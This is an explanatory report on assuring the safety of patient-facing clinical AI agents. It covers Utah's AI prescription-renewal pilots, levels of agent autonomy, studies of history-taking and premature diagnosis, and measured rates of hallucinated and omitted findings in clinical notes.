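# Safety assurance for AI agents that talk to patients, diagnose and recommend treatment

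## What these agents do and what it means to assure their safety

A patient-facing clinical agent is a system built on a language model that converses with patients and performs clinical steps such as taking a history, making a diagnosis, judging urgency or prescribing. Safety assurance means using evidence, and an argument based on it, to show that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety assurance became a practical concern in 2026. In January, Utah announced that an agent from the start-up Doctronic would renew existing prescriptions. In October, an app from Nolla Health began issuing first-time acne prescriptions there, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

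### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers have it guess each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of writing, and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve the guesses. They then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it answers questions usefully. Neither stage ensures that what the model writes about a particular patient is true. "No known allergies" is a very common phrase in medical notes, so a model can write it about a patient whom nobody asked about allergies.

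An agent is a language model with other software around it. The company writes standing instructions that set out what the agent is for, what it must ask and when it must stop. A memory keeps what the patient typed earlier, sometimes across several conversations. Connections to medical records supply facts that the patient may not recall, and tools (other programs, such as a drug-interaction checker or a link to a pharmacy) let the system act as well as write. To use these, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes the next step. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. The agent retrieves guidelines, estimates bleeding risk, checks for interactions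 and recommends a monitoring schedule. The paper calls the distinction between recommending and executing critical. It matters because when other software treats the agent's output as an order, an error can cause harm without a person having to read it or act on it.

Programs that give medical advice are much older than language models. Early decision-support systems encoded experts' knowledge as if-then rules, which, as Dinc and Ardic recount, worked in narrow fields but scaled badly. Online symptom checkers brought the same technique to the public, with a fixed list of questions, a menu of answers and a final rule that gave advice such as "see a doctor today". They were clumsy, but a tester could in principle check every branch. Statistical models came next and predicted better, though most produced only one output per case, such as a risk score. With language models, the patient can write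 anything and the system can reply with anything, so nobody can test every possible conversation. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that consumer health systems of this kind moved rapidly from prototypes to products with links to medical records and wearable devices between late 2025 and early 2026.

### The steps of a consultation

A consultation follows roughly the same steps whether a clinician or an AI agent conducts it. Suppose a 58-year-old woman complains of a headache. The clinician or agent first takes a history by asking when the headache began, how it feels, what other symptoms she has, which illnesses she has had and which medicines she takes. Her answers are recorded as findings, which are clinical facts, present or absent, such as "headache since this morning" or "no fever". Laboratory values are findings too. The clinician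 or agent uses the findings to reach a diagnosis or, more often, a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The next step is triage, which means deciding how soon and where someone should see her. This decision may be settled by a red flag, which is a symptom or combination of facts that calls for urgent assessment because it may signal a dangerous condition. For example, a headache that reached full force within seconds is a red flag because it can mean bleeding around the brain. If she can safely stay at home, the next step is treatment, with a drug and dose that must suit her other illnesses and medicines. The last step is follow-up, which covers what she should watch for, when she should come back, and whether anyone checks that the treatment worked.

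Each step depends on the one before. If nobody asks how fast the headache came on, that finding is missing, the bleed ranks lower among the possible diagnoses, and a triage decision that is reasonable given the recorded facts sends her to bed with paracetamol. Checking only the triage decision will not reveal the mistake.

Existing agents cover different parts of this sequence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a workflow that starts after a clinician has made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. The agent then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects,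 other medicines, allergies, symptoms, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Nolla's app covers nearly the whole sequence, but only for one mild complaint, acne. It scores the acne from pictures of the face, considers the score alongside the patient's medical history, picks one of eight skin medicines and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

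### A ladder of autonomy

How much an agent's mistakes matter depends partly on who sees them before they take effect. Five rungs are enough to sort the systems now in use or under trial:

1. General information. The system explains medicine without fitting the explanation to anyone, as ChatGPT does when a user asks what an MRI scan is.
2. Advice to the patient. The system makes a personal recommendation that the patient may follow or ignore, as in Doctronic's nationwide AI consultations, after which, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (2026) reports, the company routes patients to physicians.
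3. A draft that a clinician must approve. Doctronic's renewals in Utah were still here in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician had to approve every one.
4. Action reviewed afterwards. The agent acts and a clinician checks each case later, which is what Utah's terms for Nolla provide once the first 100 patients have gone through with prior review.
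5. Action reviewed only by sample. Doctronic's agreement ends here, with physicians looking at 5–10% of renewals each month.

On the top two rungs, the agent goes from the patient's complaint to an action, such as a prescription, without a clinician first deciding the individual case. As of October 2026, Doctronic had permission to operate on these rungs but had not yet done so. Press accounts have blurred this distinction. In January, Fortune (2026) wrote that an AI system was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required", although the agreement required physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals before any went to a pharmacy. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

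An agent can be given more autonomy without any change to its software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capabilities. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its levels by what an organisation is willing to take responsibility for, with the human's role ranging from "hands on" to "mind off". Under Doctronic's agreement, for example, the same agent gains autonomy after 250 patients and again after 1,000 more, provided it meets performance benchmarks.

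Published evaluation schemes have partly lagged behind. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, match tests to four levels of permitted action. At the highest level, an agent drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's signature, so their scale does not cover agents that act without one. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) does include a level at which the agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls in a human only for exceptions. Ye and colleagues add that the difficulties accumulate from level to level, so an agent that orders drugs can still go wrong in every way that a system providing general information can.

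The ladder ranks agents by authority, but more authority does not always mean more danger. Advice to wait out chest pain at home can kill, while an acne cream that no physician checked will mostly cause redness, dryness or peeling. The lower rungs also have the most users. Liu and Liu note that, according to OpenAI, over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. A user can go from "what is an MRI?" to "do I need one?" in a single message. No clinician reviews the answer, and most patients lack the training to check it themselves.

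### The case for using them

The main argument for letting agents do more on their own is access. Clinicians are scarce, particularly in rural areas, and appointments take time to get and cost money. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, justified the Doctronic pilot by saying automated renewals could lower costs and leave clinicians more time for complex cases. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay.

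Withholding an agent can also harm patients. Someone whose blood-pressure tablets run out while she waits for an appointment is at risk of a stroke, and if she has one, no incident report will mention the agent she was not allowed to use. A fair assessment has to count such harms and compare the agent with the care that patients really get. Doctronic asserts in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the agent may ask patients more questions than many of them are asked today.

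Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, however, told Straight Arrow News that removing the renewal visit removes a chance to catch side effects. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician can work out whether the drug is causing it. There is little evidence so far on how often such a remark saves someone, or how often a lapsed prescription hurts someone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, several languages and more thorough history-taking. The benefits of renewing prescriptions without a visit are still predictions, and they deserve the same scrutiny as predictions of harm.

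### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers give the words hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk strict meanings. Suppose a patient who takes ibuprofen from the supermarket asks an agent to renew apixaban, a drug against blood clots. Taking both drugs raises the chance of bleeding. (Both are on the list in Doctronic's draft agreement.) A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to patient harm. In this example, the hazard is that the agent is about to renew apixaban while its list of the patient's medicines is incomplete, and the harm is the bleed. Severity is how bad the harm is, from a bruise to a fatal haemorrhage. Likelihood is how often the harm happens, say per 10,000 renewals, and risk combines severity and likelihood.

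A developer can reduce the risk with controls. Checking a prescription database will not help in this case, because supermarket tablets are sold without a prescription. Asking patients directly about painkillers will help, except with those who forget or who do not think of ibuprofen as a medicine. The risk that remains with the controls in place is called the residual risk. It is almost never zero, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

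### Accuracy is not safety

Accuracy measures how often an agent's answers are right, while safety depends on how often and how badly patients get hurt. A more accurate agent can be less safe. In an invented example, a thousand people consult an agent about a headache. Ten have a dangerous bleed and need an ambulance, and the other 990 can stay at home.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds sent to hospital | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
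| Harmless headaches kept at home | 985 of 990 | 900 of 990 |
| Correct answers | 989 of 1,000 (98.9%) | 909 of 1,000 (90.9%) |
| Bleeds missed | 6 | 1 |
| Needless trips to hospital | 5 | 90 |

System A is more accurate by eight percentage points and misses six times as many bleeds. To compare the two on safety, one has to weight each kind of error by its severity:

expected harm = (missed bleeds × harm of a missed bleed) + (needless trips × harm of a needless trip)

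Switching from A to B avoids 5 missed bleeds but adds 85 needless trips. B is therefore safer if a missed bleed does more than 17 times the harm of a needless trip (85 ÷ 5), as a bleed in the head surely does. For a complaint where a miss would at worst delay a skin cream by a week, A might well be the better system. The counts are the same in both cases, so no accuracy figure can show which system is safer.

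Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases that the company reviewed, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That percentage doesn't show whether the four mismatches were harmless differences of preference or missed emergencies, or whether the system and the physician ever agreed on a wrong plan. For the renewal pilot, the state's status page does report how serious the disagreements were. They ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" in Doctronic's own analysis.

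### What assurance adds to testing

Assurance means justifying a claim about a system for a particular use, setting and population. A test result shows only how one version of the system scored on a given set of cases. Ye and colleagues describe assurance as showing that a system is "sufficient for a defined purpose and scope", with benchmark scores as part of the evidence. Much current practice stops at the scores. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

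The 99.2% figure concerns treatment plans in urgent care, where patients arrive with new complaints. The regulators had to decide about renewals for chronic conditions, where the danger lies more in a side effect that has developed gradually or a blood test that nobody ordered. The figure might still be relevant to renewals, but someone would have to argue why.

Safety evidence also depends on which patients it came from. Utah's terms for a third company, August AI, limit its refills to stable adults on non-controlled maintenance medicines, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Evidence from those patients would not cover a frail man just out of hospital. Similarly, a trial with confident readers would not cover the roughly 80 million Americans whom Liu and Liu count as having limited health literacy. An app that switches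 to a new model is also a new system, and the old evidence applies only as far as someone can show that it does.

The setting includes everything around the model. Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, locate risks in the data, the patient and the clinician as well as in the agent, such as a failed identity check, a patient for whom the service is unsuitable, or an alert missed among too many others. Testing the model alone covers only some of these risks. A full argument has to cover the rest and link each part of the claim to the evidence that supports it. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

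Any such argument also needs a standard of comparison. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's agent should need access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information routinely used for renewal decisions across American health care. Ordinary practice is a sensible benchmark because it is what patients would otherwise get, but it is a lenient one wherever that practice is poor.

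## Taking the history: questions not asked and facts not given

Whoever writes an exam question or case report has already picked out the facts that matter and put them into medical language, so a model that names the right diagnosis from that text has done only the last part of the diagnostic work. In conversation, the model also has to choose the questions, judge when it has asked enough, and work from whatever a layperson thinks is worth typing.

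*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who writes that they are throwing up and that it may be food poisoning. The patient also has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose because they weren't eating. Together these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A patient who sees no link between a "sugar problem" and an upset stomach has no reason to mention the diabetes or the missed dose, so the agent has to ask. The paper also cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases.

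### Choosing the questions

The first studies to turn written cases into conversations used models that have since been replaced. In CRAFT-MD, published in early 2025, a language model plays the patient from a written case and the model under test has to interview it. MediQ, from 2024, gives the model an incomplete case and lets it ask a limited number of questions. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) calls this task "ask-or-answer", because the model must also decide when it has enough information. In MediQ, simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse, as *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes.

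In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a Qwen3 model that could not ask questions chose the right answer on 69% of CRAFT-MD cases when given limited information and 91% when given the full case. This suggests that good questions could raise accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. But 69% is also a high score for a model that lacks much of the history, and a test that marks only the final answer would reward those guesses.

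Current models still tend to advise first. On 28 July 2026, Hua and colleagues tried four vague patient openings on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines. When the researchers added an instruction to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, the early advice disappeared, but the models still didn't reliably ask the decisive question. With a simulated patient who revealed facts only when asked, diabetes came up before the script forced its disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and none of three with it. The long car ride behind a possible blood clot came up in all six conversations about a sore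 calf. These are single runs on four invented cases, far too few to estimate how often models miss such facts, but they show that an agent instructed to ask before advising can still ask the wrong questions.

Information theory offers a rule for picking the next question. The system takes its current probabilities for the possible diagnoses, measures how uncertain they are, and picks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most:

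expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

*MedClarify* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its questions by a criterion of this kind. Its developers tested it on published cases, removing one group of facts at a time, such as the laboratory tests or the past medical history. The agent ranked the right diagnosis first more often than its underlying model did when asking questions without the criterion.

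The most informative question may not be the one that checks for the most dangerous condition. Suppose a headache has a 50% chance of being a migraine, a 49% chance of being a tension headache and a 1% chance of being a brain bleed. A question that settled whether it was a migraine would gain 1 bit of information, while one that settled whether it was a bleed would gain about 0.08 bits. An agent that chose questions by information alone would ask about migraine first and might never ask about a bleed.

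Any such rule also depends on the right diagnoses being on the list. If the bleed isn't there, the model is less likely to ask how fast the headache came on. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a test of 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, which reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the candidate diagnoses.

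### Stopping too early

Auger and Scott (2026) examined what happens when the history is too short in a preprint, *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They invented 1,000 headache patients and had a simulated doctor ask each one between 20% and 100% of a list of 40 questions. GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts. With the full history, GPT-5.2 listed the true diagnosis in 97.5% of cases. Among patients with an emergency such as a bleed or meningitis, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 7.0% when it had the full history and 42.9% when the doctor had asked only a fifth of the questions. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

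When Auger and Scott asked about scans and lumbar punctures, the models could reply that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 did so in 5.2% of cases with full histories and in only 13.8% with the shortest ones. Auger and Scott suggest that the models treat missing information as evidence that a symptom is absent. If a patient's headache started suddenly but nobody asked about its onset, a model that assumes it started gradually will judge the case to be milder than it is. The experiment does not show how often an agent would stop asking questions this early, since the models only read transcripts and could not ask anything.

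Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured how well models time their diagnoses. They split 1,050 published case reports into single facts, about 26 per case, and showed them one at a time to nine open-weight models (which anyone can download). After each fact, the model could wait for the next one or commit to one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other AI models had marked the earliest point at which the facts ruled out every wrong diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. Committing before that point counted as a timing error even if the diagnosis was correct, and so did waiting past it.

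The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, committed to a diagnosis too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and later models did so less often (24.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash), but they often waited when they already had enough evidence, or never answered. Surprisingly, "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, pushed early commitment above 94% in all seven models tested, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, because in the runs that reached the point of sufficient evidence, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. When Feng and colleagues held back premature answers until that point, accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

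Patients ramble, repeat themselves and remember things late in long conversations, and the order in which they give facts can also affect the outcome. When Feng and colleagues changed only the order of the early facts, the outcome changed in 29.0–52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Misleading facts shifted the models towards a wrong diagnosis even after the models had enough information to settle on the right one. These percentages can't be taken as error rates for a consumer app, because the study used published case reports, which lean towards unusual illness, and its nine models did not include those behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

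### How AMIE conducts an interview

Google's research agent AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an attempt to build the missing discipline into the software around the model. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the version that took histories from 100 real patients before urgent-care appointments. It ran on Gemini 2.5 without any extra medical training. Throughout the conversation, the agent keeps an internal record with four parts: a summary of the patient so far, a working list of diagnoses, the information gaps that matter, and a draft plan. Each new answer can change all four, and the gaps and the diagnoses determine what the agent asks next. The conversation has five phases, each with its own instructions to the model:

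1. Intake. The agent establishes rapport and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking. It asks about symptoms and background, generating each question from its current diagnoses and gaps instead of following a fixed script.
3. Diagnostic validation. It asks further questions to separate the remaining candidates and revises the list if necessary. Before going on, it summarises its understanding to the patient and invites corrections.
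4. Assessment. It presents possible diagnoses and options, worded tentatively, for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
5. Wrap-up. It checks that the patient has understood, takes further questions, and can still update the assessment.

An explicit list of gaps addresses the failure that Auger and Scott describe, because it records unknown facts separately. But the same model writes the list, so any question it never generates will be missing. The summary has a similar limit. A patient can correct a wrong date or a symptom on the wrong side, but the vomiting patient could agree with everything in a summary that leaves out diabetes.

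Supervising physicians watched every conversation in the clinic and stopped none, though one stepped in to clarify a patient's symptoms and rule out a possible emergency. In two other conversations, the patient's real concern differed from the reason given for the appointment. The researchers had to exclude both patients because one concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health. The study had no comparison group using a version without the read-back summary, so the number of errors the summary catches is unknown.

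### When members of the public do the typing

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of this problem, an Oxford-led study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right triage decision for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

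When given the full scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, so its rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ measurably in choosing the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency.

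The transcripts show where the information was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second reflects problems in taking the history. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never added any symptoms. Wording also mattered. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

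Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even after the model had named it, and this second loss was at least as large as the first. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Better questions would reduce only the first loss. An agent that writes the prescription itself would avoid the second because the patient doesn't have to choose, but then nobody outside the system could stop a wrong suggestion before it reached the pharmacy.

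UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the fall in accuracy to human factors, such as users entering incomplete information. That is accurate, but it is a weak defense of a medical product. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

The participants in this experiment were healthy people reading about an illness, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more forthcoming or less coherent. They were also using general chatbots, which mostly let the user lead, whereas AMIE leads the interview. The 34.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a purpose-built agent would perform, though it is a reason for the developer to test such an agent with people too.

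### Simulated patients and real ones

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues checked this method by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, in 300 conversations, using patient instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results.

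Besides being too easy, the test with simulated patients barely showed which scenarios cause trouble. If simulated results tracked human results perfectly, a scenario with a simulated score ten points higher than another's would also have a human score ten points higher, a slope of 1. The actual slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and around zero for conditions. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Multiple-choice exam questions on the same conditions were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on them while its users scored below 20%.

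This bears on most of the evidence above. Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient for their hardest test, and AMIE's developers refined its prompts partly on conversations with simulated patients. Good results in these simulations are a reason to go on to test with people. Bad results are also useful, because an agent that fails to draw a fact out of a cooperative simulation is unlikely to do better with a tired person on a phone.

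### Do newer models ask better questions?

All three models in the Oxford study date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer can fairly object that its current model is much better. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to real users. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of their randomized comparison that used current models.

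The existing evidence is indirect. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies in a set of ten simulated scenarios, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker under-triaged one. The models also asked fewer follow-up questions than the checker. This saves time, but ten scenarios are too few to show whether the omitted questions were unnecessary.

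*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) tested two AI psychiatric interviews with human volunteers and includes results for GPT-5.6 models. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of the interviews and analyzed 101 participants. Two psychologists judged each transcript without knowing which interview design had produced it. The study can show which interview works better, but it has no group without AI. The psychologists also based their reference diagnoses on the transcripts, so any fact an interview failed to bring out is missing from the reference too.

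A much larger source is the public symptom checker Symptomate, whose users choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions from 2025, including the number of questions, the triage advice and what users said they would do next. Users chose the format themselves, so differences between the two groups may come from the users rather than the format. The session logs are also anonymous, so they can't be used to find out what illness each person turned out to have.

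Clinicians also take imperfect histories. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites studies in which computerised history-taking gave better and more consistent data than physicians' records alone, partly because physicians are short of time and note things selectively. An agent has time to ask forty questions, and a direct comparison with clinicians could show whether it asks real patients the right ones.

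Such a comparison would need to include the patients for whom history-taking is hardest. Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers. The AMIE study required English as the patient's primary language and a device other than a mobile phone, and 55% of its participants reported high health literacy. Auger and Scott varied English proficiency and health literacy among their invented patients. However, a language model wrote those patients' answers from a correct list of facts, so they could express themselves badly but had no real chance to misunderstand the question.

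## Hallucinated and omitted findings

A patient can answer every question correctly and still end up with a false record, because the agent has to turn the conversation into findings. A hallucinated finding is one that the agent states or records although neither the patient nor the medical record supplied it. An omitted finding is one that somebody did supply and the agent left out. Suppose a man consults an agent about a sore left calf, which could mean a strain or a blood clot. The record of this invented conversation could go wrong in five ways:

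| Error | In the conversation | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented symptom | He mentions only pain | "Calf pain and swelling" |
| Negative recorded though never asked | Nobody asks about allergies | "No known drug allergies" |
| Altered detail | His left calf hurts | "Right calf pain" |
| False premise accepted and elaborated | He calls his blood-pressure tablet a "blood thinner" | "Takes a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation" |
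| Omission | He mentions ibuprofen in passing | Nothing about ibuprofen |

The patient is mistaken about the tablet, but the agent hallucinates atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that would explain why someone takes a blood thinner. An agent working from that record may rate a clot as less likely because the man appears to be on treatment that prevents clots.

### How the errors arise

Language models invent symptoms because they produce likely text and, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes, may not check it against reality. Descriptions of clots often mention pain and swelling together, so "swelling" is a likely next word whether or not the patient mentioned it. Note templates add to the problem because an "Allergies" heading needs an entry, and the usual one is "none known". A founder of the clinical AI firm Mendel told MDedge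 that some summaries listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies.

Models swap details most easily where a text contains several similar ones. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarized reports on removing clots from brain arteries, and 44.74% of their hallucinations concerned the side of the vessel. Models can also get numbers and dates wrong. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites a study in which GPT-4 produced 3 false scores on a cognitive test and LLaMA-2 produced 27. Google's AMIE got the date of an operation wrong in its clinic study.

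Omissions mostly come from summarizing, because a summary must leave something out and the model may misjudge what matters. For example, a summary of a visit for a sore calf may omit that the patient takes ibuprofen, which matters if a doctor considers a drug that makes bleeding more likely. An agent can also lose such details from its memory. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the software may replace the older part with a summary. In later conversations, the software may search the stored notes and load only those that resemble the current complaint, so a search for "calf pain" may well miss the ibuprofen in a note about headaches. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, counts loss, distortion and faulty retrieval of patient information as a separate class of failure in agents.

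A false finding becomes harder to detect once the agent has stored it. Suppose the man returns a month later with a chest infection. The software loads "no known drug allergies" into the model's input without the earlier conversation, in which nobody asked about allergies, and the model repeats the phrase in the new note. Checking that note against the record won't reveal the error, because the phrase came from the record. The clinical wording may also make the model more likely to accept the finding. Science-Based Medicine reports on a test of 20 models that were far more likely to accept false medical statements written in a physician's voice, and an agent's notes are written in that voice too.

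### Per sentence, per note, per patient

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, carried out what they believe is the largest manual check of notes written by a language model. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, varying the prompts and workflow, mostly with mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They calculated two rates:

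hallucination rate = unsupported sentences in the notes ÷ all sentences in the notes = 191 ÷ 12,999 = 1.47%

omission rate = relevant transcript sentences missing from the notes ÷ all transcript sentences = 1,712 ÷ 49,590 = 3.45%

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions were major. The researchers then graded the risk of the major errors using a scheme adapted from medical-device safety, in which severity ranges from brief upset for one patient to the death of several.

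A single hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations. The 450 notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, or about 0.64 and 0.19 per note. The omission rate per transcript sentence is also misleadingly low, because the sentences counted include greetings and small talk.

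A rate per sentence can sound reassuring when the rate per note is not. If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 40-sentence note is

1 − (1 − 0.015)^40 ≈ 45%

If 1.5% of an agent's sentences contain an error and errors occur independently, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. For a patient with six such notes, the chance is about 97%. Real errors probably cluster, since one misunderstood drug name can spoil several sentences. The average would still be 0.6 errors per note, but fewer notes would contain them, so 45% is more likely too high than too low. Still, a company could truthfully advertise a 1.5% error rate for an agent that puts something false in the records of nearly all its regular patients.

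Published hallucination rates are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Mendel reported at least one hallucination in almost every summary by GPT-4o or Llama 3, according to MDedge. Much of the gap between that result and the 1.47% rate could come from counting by summary instead of by sentence. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients.

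The 1.47% error rate also combines results from several workflows, including some that Asgari and colleagues tried and rejected. In one rejected workflow, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This workflow produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Over 25 notes, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 for an earlier prompt that skipped the extraction. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which was improving its own product, and they used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

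One of the two best versions had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. This is encouraging, but 25 notes are too few to prove much. A system that omitted a major fact from one note in twenty would still have a 28% chance of producing 25 notes with no major omissions. Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript also made errors, hallucinating slightly more than the model and omitting less.

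### When the agent conducts the interview

In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to question the patient itself, whereas a doctor asked the questions in those consultations. The agent, OpenManus, ran on Meta's Llama-4, and GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 214 scenarios. The researchers read the agent's reasoning and counted two kinds of hallucination. Sometimes the agent asked a question and then assumed an answer the patient had never given, and sometimes it invented results for tests it had not requested.

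The unmodified agent hallucinated 728 times, an average of 3.4 per scenario, and at least once in 97.2% of scenarios. A filter, which also ran on Llama-4, blocked 532 of these hallucinations. In 69.6% of scenarios, at least one got past the filter and the agent treated it as fact. Better instructions, worked examples and more use of tools reduced this share to 36.0%. Liu and colleagues' headline figure of 89.9% of hallucinations resolved compares those that remained in the improved agent with all those the original agent produced. The filter alone blocked about 73% of the original agent's hallucinations.

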